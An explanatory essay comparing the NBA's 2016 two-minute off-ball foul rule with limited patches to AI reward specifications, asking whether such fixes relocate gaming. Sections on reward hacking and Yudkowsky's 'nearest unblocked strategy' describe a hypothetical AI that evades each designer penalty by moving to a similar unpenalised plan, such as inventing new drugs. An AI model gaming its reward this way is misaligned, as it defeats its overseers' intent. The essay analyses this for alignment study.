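# The NBA's Two-Minute Off-Ball Foul Rule and Patches to AI Rewards: Does a Limited Fix Just Move the Gaming?

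## The foul strategy and the rule against it

Hack-a-Shaq is a defensive strategy in professional basketball in which a team deliberately fouls an opponent who shoots free throws badly, usually one without the ball, so that his free throws replace a normal attack. It is named after Shaquille O'Neal, a dominant centre of the 1990s and 2000s who made only about 53% of his free throws. The National Basketball Association (NBA), the main North American league, punishes such fouls heavily, but with one exception only in the last two minutes of a period. Otherwise it treats them as ordinary fouls. Developers who train AI systems often make similar limited fixes. When a system finds a way to collect its reward without doing the job, they block that one method under certain conditions. In both settings, people disagree about whether a limited fix eliminates the behaviour or just moves it elsewhere.

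### Fouls, free throws and the bonus

An NBA game lasts 48 minutes, split into four 12-minute quarters, with five-minute overtimes if the score is tied. "Period" means either a quarter or an overtime. Two teams of five take turns attacking. Each turn is called a possession, and the attacking team must shoot within 24 seconds. A basket in open play is worth two points, or three from long range. Points per possession measures how well an attack scores, and a very good NBA attack averages about 1.1.

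A foul is illegal contact, such as holding or pushing. A player fouled while shooting gets free throws, which are unguarded shots from a fixed line, worth one point each. Other defensive fouls bring no free throws at first, and the attacking team restarts with the ball. Once a team has used up its allowed fouls for the period, its opponents are in the bonus, and each further defensive foul gives them two free throws. According to the officials' magazine Referee, the bonus begins with the fifth team foul of a quarter, or with the second in the last two minutes if the team has not reached five by then. A player who commits a sixth foul must leave the game.

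The strategy depends most on what happens after the free throws. If the last one goes in, the fouling team gets the ball. If it misses, both teams compete for the rebound. So a defence that fouls in the bonus gives up two free throws and, most of the time, gets its own turn to attack. This hurts the defence when it fouls an average shooter, but can help when the shooter is poor enough.

The attacking team can respond by keeping the ball away from its poor shooter, so defenders foul that player when he doesn't have it. An off-ball foul, which the rulebook calls an "away-from-the-play foul", is a foul on an attacking player who neither has the ball nor is involved in the play. It lets the defence choose who shoots the free throws, whereas the attacking team controls that choice when defenders foul only the ball handler.

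### From Chamberlain to 2016

The NBA has been adjusting its rules on deliberate fouls since its fifth season. There was no shot clock then, so a leading team could hold the ball until time ran out, and the trailing team fouled to get it back. From 1950–51, a made free throw in the last three minutes was followed by a jump ball between the fouler and the shooter, instead of possession for the fouling team. According to CelticsLife's *Sustained Excellence* (2016), teams adapted by having a tall player foul a short one, who would then be at a disadvantage in the jump. Two seasons later, the league required the shooter's regular defender to jump instead. In 1953–54 it made any player with three fouls in a quarter sit out the rest of that quarter, but withdrew the rule when late fouling continued, according to the season-by-season list in Christian's NBA Rants' *Industry Rules* (2008). The shot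 clock and the team-foul limit, both introduced in 1954, did more to discourage deliberate fouls. With the shot clock, a trailing team knew it would get the ball back within 24 seconds without fouling.

The problem returned in another form with Wilt Chamberlain, who was too good to bench late in a close game but made only about half of his free throws. On November 13, 1966, the Chicago Bulls, then a new team, deliberately fouled him six times in the fourth quarter and stayed close to Philadelphia until Chamberlain's coach took him out. He made 6 of 17 free throws that night, according to Basketball Reference's *Philadelphia 76ers at Chicago Bulls Box Score, November 13, 1966*. Late in games, defenders chased Chamberlain around the floor, well away from the ball, while he ran to avoid them.

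The league responded with a special penalty for off-ball fouls late in the game, though its exact date is uncertain. Ding (2018), in *NBA Must Outlaw 'Hack-a-Shaq' Tactic Once and for All*, dates it to 1967 and names Chamberlain's free throws as the cause. CelticsLife reports that commissioner J. Walter Kennedy announced a change on strategic fouling on December 22, 1966, effective immediately, but doesn't give the terms. The list in Christian's NBA Rants doesn't include an off-ball rule. An announcement less than six weeks after the Chicago game would fit, so the 1966–67 season is the best guess. Before 2016, for an off-ball foul in the last two minutes of the fourth quarter or of overtime, the fouled team chose any of its players on the floor to shoot one free throw, and then kept the ball.

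The rule removed both reasons for the foul, since the defence could no longer pick the shooter and did not get the ball. But the rule applied only at the end of the game, when teams had mostly fouled to save time. Don Nelson, the coach of the Dallas Mavericks, instead wanted to lower the other team's scoring, which is worth doing at any point in a game.

Nelson tried it on December 29, 1997 against Dennis Rodman of the Chicago Bulls, who was making 38.6% of his free throws. Bend Bulletin's *League would like Hack-a-Shaq to be a memory* (2016) reports that Nelson gave the job to a rookie, Bubba Wells, who grabbed Rodman repeatedly, whether or not he had the ball. Rodman even tried to hide behind the baseline. Wells reached the six-foul limit after three minutes of playing time, still a record. Rodman made 9 of 12 free throws and Dallas lost its twelfth game in a row, but Nelson thought the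 plan was sound. On November 7, 1999 he used it on O'Neal, who made 10 of 23. Phil Jackson, O'Neal's coach, pointed out that Nelson sat on the league's rules committee and compared his treatment of rules to Richard Nixon's.

The name "Hack-a-Shaq" is older than the tactic it now describes. Newspaper quotations in Barry Popik's *Hack-a-Player or Hack-a-Shaq (basketball foul strategy)* show it in print by January 1995, when it meant fouling O'Neal after he had caught the ball near the basket. This report uses the term in its later sense.

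By the 2000 playoffs, other coaches had adopted the strategy. Portland fouled O'Neal so often that one 12-minute quarter took 53 minutes to play. Jackson suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Jackson Not Asking for 3 to Make 2* that the league might stretch the two-minute rule "to three minutes or whatever", and Rod Thorn, a league vice president, expected the owners to discuss it. A few weeks later, Indiana sent O'Neal to the line for a record 39 free throws in one game of the Finals. The Record-Courier's *los angeles lakers outpace indiana 111 to104* reported that he made 18 and his team won anyway. The owners did not change the rule.

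The debate resumed in 2008, after San Antonio used the strategy to help eliminate O'Neal's Phoenix team from the playoffs. A columnist complained in FIBA's *Revolutionary ideas* that the league's competition committee had studied ways to limit the strategy and chosen none of them. Hoops Analyst quoted Stu Jackson, a league official, telling reporters that a change would mean "rewarding a player for a lack of skill". As late as 2015, the commissioner, Adam Silver, thought a change unlikely. Then the number of deliberate off-ball fouls jumped, from 115 in the 2013–14 regular season to 420 in 2015–16, and Silver sought support for a change from a majority of the owners.

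### The July 2016 change

The owners approved new rules on July 12, 2016, for the 2016-17 season. Youngmisuk (2016) reported in *NBA tries to curb 'hack-a' strategy by tweaking away-from-play rules* that Silver called the result a compromise. Time.Graphics' *rule changes 2017* reproduces the opening of the league's text, which has three clauses.

The first extends the old penalty from the last two minutes of the fourth quarter and overtime to the last two minutes of every period. In a game without overtime, the penalty now covers 8 of the 48 minutes, up from 2.

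The second clause covers the inbounds pass, the throw from outside the lines that restarts play. If a defender commits a foul before the thrower releases the ball, the attacking team gets one free throw and keeps possession. This applies "at any point during the game", so it is the exception to the two-minute limit. The clause is also stricter because the defender's intention does not matter. It expressly includes ordinary basketball contact, such as a defender fighting past an opponent who is blocking his way.

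Under the third clause, which covers dangerous fouls, jumping on an opponent's back to commit a deliberate foul is now presumed to be a flagrant foul. The league uses that category for unnecessary or excessive contact, and the penalty is two free throws and possession. Referees could already call such fouls flagrant, but the call was not automatic, according to the league statement in 13News Now. The clause increases the penalty for this method of fouling but not for a gentle grab of the arm.

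People often misread the first clause as saying that off-ball fouls lead to free throws only in the last two minutes. They lead to free throws all game long, once the fouling team has used up its allowance. That is the whole point of the strategy. The two-minute rule puts a different and worse penalty in place of the usual one:

| Off-ball foul | Free throws | Who shoots | Who gets the ball next |
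|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the period, before the bonus | None | Nobody | The attacking team keeps it |
| Earlier in the period, in the bonus | Two | The fouled player | The fouling team, if the last shot goes in |
| Last two minutes of the period | One | Any teammate on the court, or the fouled player | The attacking team keeps it |

If a team grabs a poor shooter away from the ball with 90 seconds left in a quarter, the other team's best shooter will probably make one free throw, and his team keeps the ball. With three minutes left, the same foul gives the poor shooter two free throws, and the fouling team usually gets the ball back. Before 2016, the strategy carried no extra penalty in the first 46 minutes of a game. theScore's *Silver says changes to Hack-A-Shaq rules unlikely* said that nothing discouraged it in those minutes, which is slightly overstated because each foul still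 counted toward a player's limit of six. Since 2016, there has been no extra penalty in 40 minutes of the game, leaving aside fouls before an inbounds pass.

The two-minute length is arbitrary. The women's league had a one-minute version until it announced a switch to two minutes for its 2016 season. Its penalty is the same, one free throw by any player in the game and possession (WNBA, 2015). Coaches know where the cutoff is. In the 2025 playoffs, the Boston Celtics fouled the New York Knicks' Mitchell Robinson, a 52% free-throw shooter, before the two-minute mark of each period.

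### What can happen after a limited fix

A rule of this kind is a scoped patch, meaning a fix that applies only under stated conditions. The conditions may be a stretch of time, as in the first clause of 2016, or a situation or a kind of act, as in the other two. Together they make up the patch's window, and the edge of the window is its boundary. "Gaming" here means using the rules to gain an advantage that their makers did not want to give. Once a patch has closed a window, five things can happen to it:

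- Persistence: gaming outside the window goes on at its old rate. Teams foul Detroit's Andre Drummond in the first ten minutes of a quarter exactly as often as they did before 2016.
- Relocation: gaming outside the window rises because the window was closed. A coach who would have fouled Drummond with one minute left in the second quarter does it earlier in the quarter.
- Boundary concentration: the relocated gaming gathers just outside the window. The extra fouls on Drummond come with between two and three minutes left.
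- Substitution: gaming continues inside the window in a form that the patch does not name. With a minute left, defenders wait until Drummond catches the ball and foul him then.
- Shrinkage: total gaming falls, because some of it is not worth doing elsewhere. The coach would have fouled Drummond at the end of the quarter, sees no gain in doing so earlier, and plays normal defence.

These can occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents fouled Drummond off the ball 100 times a season in the newly covered minutes and 300 times in the minutes that stayed open, and that the new penalty ended the first 100. If the 300 stays the same, the fouling has persisted outside the window but shrunk overall, from 400 to 300. If that figure rises to 400 because of the patch, all the fouls from the covered minutes have moved. If it rises to 350 for the same reason, half have moved. The later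 season's data alone can't distinguish these cases, because 350 fouls in the open minutes could be a rise or a fall from the earlier season.

Substitution is harder to detect. A foul on Drummond while he has the ball is not an off-ball foul, so it would be missing from all of these figures, and the patch would look more successful than it was. Teams made a similar substitution in the early 1950s, when they still fouled in the last three minutes but had big men foul little men because the big men were likely to win the jump.

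In AI, the counterpart of the rulebook is the reward specification, the written or learned rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. These scores shape the system's policy, which is its learned way of choosing actions. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a system scores well on the specified reward but fails to do what its designers wanted.

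## The view that gaming moves to the unpenalised minutes

When the league announced its 2016 rule change, Adam Silver estimated that it would cut deliberate off-ball fouls by 45%. Claire McNear of The Ringer wrote that bad shooters would instead "probably just be fouled earlier in each quarter". She cited a game that January in which the Houston Rockets fouled Andre Drummond 12 times in the first two and a half minutes of the third quarter. The third quarter had no special penalty at the time, so the Rockets weren't fouling early to avoid one. But the game shows how many deliberate fouls a team can commit long before the last two minutes of a quarter.

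McNear's prediction rests on two claims. The first is that teams still benefit from fouling a poor shooter in the minutes the rule doesn't cover. The second is that penalising these fouls in the last two minutes makes teams commit more of them in the rest of the game. The arithmetic supports the first claim for the worst shooters, but the second needs further assumptions.

### What a foul is worth on each side of the line

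*Van Gundy* (2016), an Associated Press report carried by Spin.ph in January of that year, lists the three most-hacked players as Drummond, Houston's Dwight Howard and DeAndre Jordan of the Los Angeles Clippers. Together they drew nearly 70% of these fouls and made 40.8% of the resulting free throws. At that rate, two free throws yield an average of 2 × 0.408 = 0.82 points.

A normal possession yields more points than two free throws by a 40.8% shooter. In Basketball Reference's ratings for the 2025–26 season, the 30 teams average 115.8 points per 100 possessions, or 1.16 points each. Early that season, The Ringer (2025) reported that the league was on pace for the highest scoring rate in its history. A decade earlier, the average was about 1.08 outside the bonus and 1.10 in it, according to Fox Sports. A defence that swaps a normal possession for those free throws therefore saves about 0.34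 points at today's scoring rate, and would have saved about 0.29 in 2016. Better offences have made the foul more tempting since the league changed the rule.

In the last two minutes, if the attacking team's best shooter makes 85% of his free throws, the single free throw is worth 0.85 points. His team then plays a normal possession worth 1.16, for a total of 2.01, so the foul gives it 0.85 points more than it would otherwise expect. The fouled player's own shooting doesn't affect this total, so on points alone the defence has no reason to foul even a player who misses every free throw.

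Before the two-minute mark, the saving shrinks whenever the attacking team rebounds a missed last free throw. NBA Math's *Hack-a-Shaq Math* puts the chance of that at 12% and the value of an offensive rebound at 1.11 points. For a player who makes a share *p* of his free throws, the foul therefore gives up

2*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.12 × 1.11 points.

Setting this equal to 1.16 gives a break-even percentage of 55%. NBA Math, using 2017–18 scoring, got about 50% for the league's weakest attack and 56% for Houston's. Its method is rougher because it adds the full value of a rebound to every possession, even when the shot goes in.

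Some teams rebound much better than 12%. John Ezekowitz, a former analyst for the Phoenix Suns, studied the Clippers for the website FiveThirtyEight. Business Insider's *Even in a win, the flaws in the Spurs' strategy...* reports two of his results. The Clippers recovered 21% of Jordan's missed free throws. Their defence was also 0.04 points per possession better after free throws, because free throws give everyone time to get back into position. Both effects eat into the saving:

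| What the calculation includes | Points the foul gives up (40.8% shooter) | Saving against 1.16 | Break-even percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free throws only | 0.82 | 0.34 | 58% |
| Free throws and an average rebounding team | 0.90 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Free throws and the Clippers' rebounding | 0.95 | 0.20 | 52% |
| The same, plus a better defence afterwards | 0.99 | 0.16 | 50% |

Jordan, Howard and Drummond were well below all four break-even figures, but few other players are. Among regular players in 2017–18, NBA Math found only six who made fewer than half their free throws. Mitchell Robinson, the 52% shooter whom Boston fouled in the 2025 playoffs, is a marginal target, because each foul on him saves the defence about 0.05 points against an average attack with average rebounding.

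For a bad enough shooter, though, fouling before the two-minute mark is much better than fouling after it. Suppose a coach plans to foul such a player deliberately on one of two possessions, one just before the mark and one just after. Any competent coach would choose the earlier possession, because it is better by 0.26 + 0.85, or about 1.1 points, which is nearly what a team scores on a normal possession.

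But before 2016, at least in the first three quarters, he could hack on both possessions and save 0.26 points each time. The new penalty removed only the later saving. So the points calculation explains why hacking would persist before the two-minute mark, but not why it would increase there.

### Whether hacking pays in practice

The calculation leaves out much of what happens in a real game, including how well the fouling team scores once it gets the ball. For ESPN's *Sure it's not basketball, but the Hack-a-Shaq works*, Kevin Pelton tried to account for this by recording the results of both teams' possessions, including the fouling team's attacks against a defence that had time to set up. He searched the play-by-play records of the 2014–15 season and found 222 deliberate fouls meant to send a bad shooter to the line. Teams committed them against 23 players, and 109 were against Jordan.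 Pelton concluded that the strategy works, and that San Antonio's Gregg Popovich, who used it more than any other coach, also had the most success with it.

Jordan made up almost half the sample, so the verdict is largely about him. Pelton's 2016 follow-up, an animated film that Uproxx described, compared fouls on Jordan and Drummond with fouls on other players. When opponents deliberately fouled Jordan or Drummond, the Clippers and the Pistons scored less per possession than the Philadelphia 76ers, then the worst team in the league. Deliberately fouling anyone else was a mistake, because the fouled team scored more per possession than the Golden State Warriors, who had the best attack. VICE Sports likewise called the strategy a poor one in most circumstances.

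A foul that gives away points in the eleventh minute of a quarter also gives them away in the eighth, so a coach who understands this has no reason to move it. Uproxx expected the number of fouls to drop without a rule change once teams learned that only two players were worth hacking. The relocation view is therefore strongest for the very few players who are worth hacking.

Even against Jordan, the fouling team could hurt itself. Business Insider describes a game in which San Antonio fouled him five times between 4:50 and 2:49 of the fourth quarter, then stopped well before the two-minute mark. He made 4 of 10 free throws, but the Clippers rebounded two of the misses, and San Antonio's lead shrank from five points to two. Manu Ginobili lost count of his fouls and fouled out soon after the game's closing stretch began. Tim Duncan, the team's best defender near the basket, had to play the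 last nine minutes one foul from leaving the game. San Antonio won in overtime.

Houston did worse in a 2015 playoff game that numberFire's *How Game 4 in the Rockets-Clippers Series...* analysed possession by possession. On 13 first-half trips to the line, Jordan scored 10 points, or 0.77 per trip, when the Clippers normally scored about 1.17 per possession with him on the floor. Fouling him therefore saved Houston 0.40 points per trip. On the 13 possessions that followed, Houston scored 9 points, or 0.69 each, against its usual 1.07, partly because it had put weak players on the floor to commit the fouls. That drop of 0.38 points per possession cancelled nearly all of the saving. Thirteen possessions are far too few to settle anything, but they show how fouling can reduce the opponent's scoring without helping the team that fouls.

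The league's own figures, as Spin.ph reports them, also count against hacking, but only weakly. By January 2016, teams that fouled while leading had won 56% of the time, and teams that fouled while trailing had won 17%. Trailing teams usually lose anyway, so we can learn little from these numbers about the effect of the foul. A fair test would compare the fouling teams with teams that faced the same score and time left but defended normally.

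Another argument for hacking doesn't depend on saving points. The physicist Brian Skinner (2011) points out in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* that a team with the lead wants the rest of the game to be predictable, because a large swing in the score can only hurt it. If a team tries *N* shots worth *v* points each and makes a share *p* of them, the variance of its score (a measure of how widely the total can swing) is *v*²*Np*(1 − *p*). This is 4*Np*(1 − *p*) for *N* two-point shots and half as much, 2*Np*(1 − *p*), for 2*N* free throws at the same percentage. A leading team can therefore gain by fouling even when the fouls give the opponent slightly more points on average.

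In Skinner's example, the favoured team makes 55% of its two-point shots. Its opponent makes 50% of its two-point shots and 55% of its free throws, so fouling raises the opponent's average from 1.00 to 1.10 points per possession. To compare strategies, Skinner divides the expected final margin by its standard deviation. The strategy with the higher result wins more often. With these percentages, fouling is the better strategy once the favoured team's lead exceeds about 0.63 points for each possession a team has left. That means a lead of about 13 points when each team has 20 possessions left, and about 6 when each has 10.

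The gain is tiny, however. With an 8-point lead and ten possessions left, Skinner's formula gives the favourite a 97.8% chance of winning if it defends normally and 98.1% if it fouls. Fouling a 40.8% free-throw shooter raises the chance to about 99.8%, but it also reduces the points the favourite can expect to concede.

The effect may be larger today because teams shoot more three-pointers, whose results vary more. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) compares a two-pointer that goes in 60% of the time with a three-pointer that goes in 40% of the time. Both are worth 1.2 points on average, but the three-pointer has more than twice the variance. It is doubtful that coaches act on such reasoning, since the paper cites research in which players with a large lead took more three-pointers when they should have taken fewer.

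Skinner's result, unlike the points calculation, shows the foul becoming more attractive to a leading team as the game runs down, because a smaller lead is enough to justify it. This rise in value is one of the conditions needed for fouls to gather at a boundary.

### When fouls gather at a boundary

Suppose that in a simplified 12-minute quarter, a coach can use three fouls, at most one per minute, and a foul in minute *t* is worth *t* units to him. Without a patch, he fouls in minutes 10, 11 and 12, for a total of 33 units. If the league rules out fouls in minutes 11 and 12, he does best to foul in minutes 8, 9 and 10, for a total of 27.

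The foul in minute 10 was there before the patch. The other two have moved, and all three now fall just before the penalised minutes. Viewers see as many fouls as before. The coach has lost 6 of his 33 units, or 18%, so he gains less from the strategy but uses it just as often. If he could foul more than once in a minute, the fouls would be even more crowded, with all three in minute 12 before the patch and in minute 10 after it.

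So far the fouls have been free. If each one costs the coach something, such as a player's progress towards the six-foul limit or a weaker attack afterwards, some of them are no longer worth committing in an earlier minute:

| Cost of each foul | Fouls without the patch | Fouls with minutes 11 and 12 closed | Fouls that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minutes 10, 11 and 12 | Minutes 8, 9 and 10 | Two |
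| 8.5 | Minutes 10, 11 and 12 | Minutes 9 and 10 | One |
| 9.5 | Minutes 10, 11 and 12 | Minute 10 | None |

At a cost of 9.5, a foul in minute 9 would leave the coach half a unit worse off, so he defends normally instead. The patch therefore eliminates two fouls in the last row, whereas it moved two in the first. The coach behaves identically in all three rows before the patch, so someone who watched only the unpatched game could not tell which result to expect.

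The limit of three fouls matters just as much, because the patch moves fouls to other minutes only if the coach had been saving them for the minutes it covers. Suppose he can commit as many fouls as he likes, still one a minute, with no downside. He fouls in all 12 minutes without the patch and in the first ten with it. The gaming persists with fewer fouls, and none of them move, because he was already fouling in every minute that remains unpenalised. The same holds if each foul takes 9.5 off what he gains from it. He then fouls in minutes 10, 11 and 12 before the patch, and only in minute 10 after it.

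Fouls must also be worth more as the window approaches. If a foul were worth 5 units in every minute, the coach would have no reason to prefer minute 10 to minute 2, and any displaced fouls could occur in any unpenalised minute of the quarter.

Finally, the coach has to know where the boundary is. Suppose the league tossed a coin before each quarter, kept the result secret, and closed either the last two minutes or the last four. Suppose also that a foul in a closed minute was worth 20 units less than usual. A foul in minute 10 would be worth 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of zero. A foul in minute 9 would average −1. The coach would move his fouls to minutes 6, 7 and 8, for a total of 21. The fouls would still cluster at the end of the safe period, but they would be worth less to him.

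An NBA coach can see the boundary, since the clock hangs above the court. The other conditions hold less well. Each player has six fouls, but a team can use the fouls of a substitute who would otherwise hardly play. In the January 2016 game against Detroit, Houston started the second half with such a substitute, K.J. McDaniels, who committed five fouls in nine seconds, according to VICE Sports. A coach with several players like that is closer to having unlimited fouls, which suggests that the gaming would persist. But the team's attack is weaker while those players are on the floor, as Houston's was against the Clippers.

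The value of a foul also doesn't rise steadily through the quarter, because two missed free throws hurt a team as much in the third minute as in the tenth. By Skinner's argument, a leading team has a reason to prefer late fouls, but mainly near the end of the game, which the penalty already covered before 2016, so the first three quarters need a different explanation.

An off-ball foul has no immediate value before the bonus. Only 25.7% of possessions in 2015–16 were in the bonus, according to FanSided's *Examining the State of Hack-A-Shaq* (2016), and because fouls accumulate during a quarter, those possessions come disproportionately late. McDaniels's five quick fouls brought the bonus forward, but they used up nearly all of his own allowance.

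A team that wants to move its hacking out of the last two minutes must therefore do it between the arrival of the bonus and the two-minute mark, unless it spends fouls early to reach the bonus sooner. This short window could crowd the relocated fouls near the two-minute mark even if each one were worth the same. A cluster of fouls just before the mark is also weak evidence of relocation, because the bonus would produce some clustering there under any rule.

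### Nearest unblocked strategy

Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, has a general version of the same argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's early writers, developed it in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Suppose a system ranks its options and finds that *X* is best, but its designers dislike *X* and penalise it. The system may then choose *X′*, the option most like *X* that the penalty doesn't cover.

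His main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 units for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of banned substances, and it looks into inventing a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to pay humans to take drugs, and later to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty stops the plan it targets. The AI even goes back to taking out the garbage for a while, until it becomes capable enough to carry out new plans.

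The AI in this story ranks plans by how much happiness they produce, and whatever made heroin score well makes cocaine score well too. In an earlier wording of the entry, preserved in LessWrong's edit history, the system is not "secretly an evil genie" that wants the bad outcome. NBA coaches similarly want only to lower the other team's score, and have no attachment to fouling in the last two minutes.

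Yudkowsky says the argument depends on three assumptions. First, the system searches for whatever best meets some criterion, as an agent does when it picks actions by their consequences. A system that only repeated a fixed habit would not look for a substitute if someone blocked that habit. Second, the domain it searches is too rich for the designers to list every similar option. In tic-tac-toe they could forbid the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role, but they can't do that with drugs. Third, the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because its programmers can define checkmate precisely.

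The twelve-minute quarter shows that blocking the best option leads to a similar bad one only if that option still beats behaving well. At a cost of 9.5, the coach's next-best use of a foul, in minute 9, was worse than ordinary defence, so he stopped. Yudkowsky's AI goes back to the garbage for the same reason. In his story, the trouble returns when the AI becomes able to think of more plans, so his argument is mainly a prediction about systems that keep getting more capable. A patch may work well on today's system but fail on a stronger one with the same goal.

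The two-minute rule only partly fits this argument. A quarter has 12 minutes, so the league knew which ones it was leaving unpenalised. Fouls that move to the tenth minute exploit a gap that the owners accepted as a compromise. The kinds of foul are much harder to list than the minutes. FanSided pointed out in April 2016 that even a stricter rule would leave more natural ways to foul a poor shooter, such as a "loose ball" foul in the scramble for a rebound. Some teams had already tried fouling during free throws by jumping on players' backs. Switching to other kinds of foul is closer to the problem Yudkowsky describes, and a longer penalty period would not solve it.

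Yudkowsky concludes that designers should restrict a system to plans that people have approved, rather than let it consider every plan not on a banned list. A commenter whom he addresses as Paul agreed that adding penalties to a maximiser "looks totally doomed", but doubted that sensible developers would build one. Yudkowsky replied that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced systems will search a rich space of options for the maximum of anything. Paul had in mind "approval agents", which choose the actions that a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky suspected that these too would turn out to be maximisers once someone worked out in detail how to build them.

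## The view that a partial fix removes more than it moves

The NBA set out to reduce Hack-a-Shaq, not end it. Kiki VanDeWeghe, the league's head of basketball operations, said in a statement that the new rules should curb the rise in off-ball fouls "without eliminating the strategy entirely" (Corner 2016, Reuters). Silver forecast a 45% cut. By that standard, the change could succeed even if some fouls moved to other minutes, as long as more disappeared than moved. How many would disappear depends largely on why teams were fouling.

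### A compromise between owners

The league objected partly to the time the fouls added. Silver wanted games to last two and a half hours, and according to Bleacher Report's *Mark Cuban Comments on NBA Potentially Changing Hack-a-Shaq Rules*, he said that three or more deliberate fouls could add 11 minutes to a game. By April 2016 he saw a consensus forming that the league should act, but no consensus on how. Changing a playing rule requires a two-thirds vote of the teams, and some executives wanted to keep a way to punish poor free-throw shooters. ClutchPoints' *Mark Cuban voted against the Hack-a-Shaq rule changes* presents the partial rule as an attempt to satisfy both camps. Silver's remarks after the vote fit that interpretation. Youngmisuk reported that he called the change a compromise that fell short of what some people wanted, denied that it was cosmetic, and left open the possibility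 of revisiting the subject.

Mark Cuban, the owner of the Dallas Mavericks, voted against the change. "Rewarding incompetence is never a good business strategy," he told ESPN. In April, theScore's *Cuban* had quoted him as saying that a change would reward a player who could not shoot a free throw "like a 10-year-old". He thought the league had plenty of other ways to speed up games. He also denied that hacking spoiled them, arguing in ABC7 New York's *intentional foul* that fans feel more a part of the game when a team is doing it.

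Larry Brown Sports (2016) replied that the NBA sells entertainment, and that most fans don't want to watch a bad shooter miss repeated free throws. The Washington Times (2016) described fans groaning and changing the channel whenever a team fouled on purpose, and reported that even the coaches who used the strategy said they disliked it.

Cuban's point about incompetence would be stronger against a penalty covering the whole game. Under the 2016 rule, opponents can still exploit a poor free-throw shooter in 40 of the 48 minutes. The objection also doesn't apply to some of the fouls the league wanted to stop, because penalizing them doesn't reward bad shooting. Silver said that teams often fouled at the end of quarters to gain an extra possession, and that their targets weren't always particularly bad free-throw shooters.

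### Three reasons to foul off the ball

Teams foul off the ball to lower the other team's scoring, to win the last possession of a quarter, or to stop the clock when they are behind. A rule against these fouls in the last two minutes affects each motive differently.

Fouling to lower the other team's scoring is the easiest kind to move. Two free throws by a 40.8% shooter are worth as little in the seventh minute of a quarter as in the eleventh, provided the fouling team has reached the bonus. The score doesn't have to be close. In November 2023, the Boston Celtics fouled Andre Drummond, then with the Chicago Bulls, while leading by 32 points. They needed to win by at least 23 to be sure of advancing in the league's in-season tournament, so each point they conceded still mattered. The earlier points calculation suggests, though, that fouling for this reason is more likely to persist in the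 open minutes than to increase there.

Fouling to get the last possession of a quarter is a different case. Gregg Popovich, San Antonio's coach, was the best-known user of this tactic. In May 2008, the ESPN columnist John Hollinger picked San Antonio's use of Hack-a-Shaq as the best tactic of the first two playoff rounds. Popovich used it to prevent three-point attempts, and he also had his players foul with 25 seconds or less left in a quarter so that San Antonio would get the ball back for the final shot.

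Suppose the opponents get the ball with 24 seconds left in the second quarter. They can hold it until the last moment, so the defence won't get another turn before half-time. For simplicity, assume every possession is worth 1 point and ignore rebounds. With normal defence, the defending team gives up 1 point. If it immediately fouls a 70% free-throw shooter off the ball, it gives up 1.4 points but gains a possession worth 1, for a net loss of 0.4. Fouling is therefore 0.6 points better than normal defence, even against a decent shooter.

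Five minutes earlier, the defence would have had the next possession anyway. The same foul gives up 1.4 points instead of 1 and gains nothing in return:

| Off-ball foul on a 70% shooter, in the bonus | Gain or loss against normal defence |
|---|---|
| Last 24 seconds of the second quarter, before 2016 | +0.60 points |
| Last 24 seconds of the second quarter, since 2016 | −0.85 points |
| Five minutes earlier, under either rule | −0.40 points |

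The second row assumes, as before, that the attacking team's best shooter makes 85% of his free throws. A coach who does this calculation stops fouling the 70% shooter altogether. He has no reason to foul at 2:01 instead, because the foul gains an extra possession only when the opponents could otherwise run out the clock. With much more than 24 seconds left, the shot clock makes them give up the ball in time for another attack. The league's two-minute window therefore covers the whole period when this foul is useful, with more than a minute to spare.

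The coach can still foul the player with the ball. The off-ball penalty doesn't apply, so the foul brings two ordinary free throws and the fouling team gets the last possession. If the ball handler makes 85% of his free throws, the defence gains 2 − 1.7 = 0.3 points, half of what it gained by fouling the 70% shooter. It gains nothing if a closely guarded last shot is worth only 0.85 points to either team. So the rule makes the manoeuvre less valuable, but coaches could sometimes still use it by fouling the ball handler, and a count of off-ball fouls would miss those cases.

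Fouling to stop the clock, the third motive, can move only partly to earlier in the game. A team with a late lead can use nearly all 24 seconds of each possession, but a quick foul ends the possession in a few seconds and leaves the trailing team more time to catch up. A second saved in the eighth minute of the fourth quarter is as useful as one saved in the twelfth. In November 2017, the Washington Wizards trailed the Philadelphia 76ers by 24 points in the third quarter and began to foul Ben Simmons, who was making 56% of his free throws that season. He made 15 of 29 free throws in the game, taking 24 of the 29 in the fourth quarter. Philadelphia's lead had shrunk to five points by the end.

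But the earlier a coach moves these fouls, the less he gains from them. A leading team has less reason to run down the clock early in the game, so each foul saves less time, and the coach can't yet know whether he will need that time. The 2016 change hardly affected the motive to save time, because the last two minutes of the game already carried the penalty, and a team eight points behind at the end of the first quarter has 36 minutes to recover.

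In the minutes the rule newly covered, teams fouled mainly to lower their opponents' scoring or to get the last possession. If most of those fouls were for the last possession, the rule should have eliminated far more fouls than it moved. Silver said fouls for the last possession were frequent but didn't say what share they made up, so we can't tell how large the effect was from the motives alone.

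### What an earlier foul costs

Some earlier fouls are less worthwhile even for a coach who only wants to lower the other team's scoring. One reason is that it can take fewer fouls to reach the bonus in the last two minutes. A team with no fouls in the quarter has to commit four before it can start hacking in the eighth minute, but before 2016 it had to commit only one to start in the eleventh.

Reaching the bonus early also means that, for the rest of the quarter, an accidental foul on a good shooter gives him two free throws. This disadvantage looks small. Around 2016, teams averaged about 1.10 points per possession in the bonus and 1.08 outside it, so 15 extra possessions in the bonus would have given the opponent about 0.3 more points. One foul on a 40.8% shooter saved about as much. The disadvantage might deter a coach who plans a single foul, but probably not one who plans ten.

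The six-foul limit discourages hacking equally at any time, because a foul in the eighth minute counts the same towards a player's limit as one in the eleventh. It can still deter a team from fouling earlier instead if doing so would help only a little. But a team can assign the fouls to a substitute whose foul count matters little to it, as Houston did with K.J. McDaniels.

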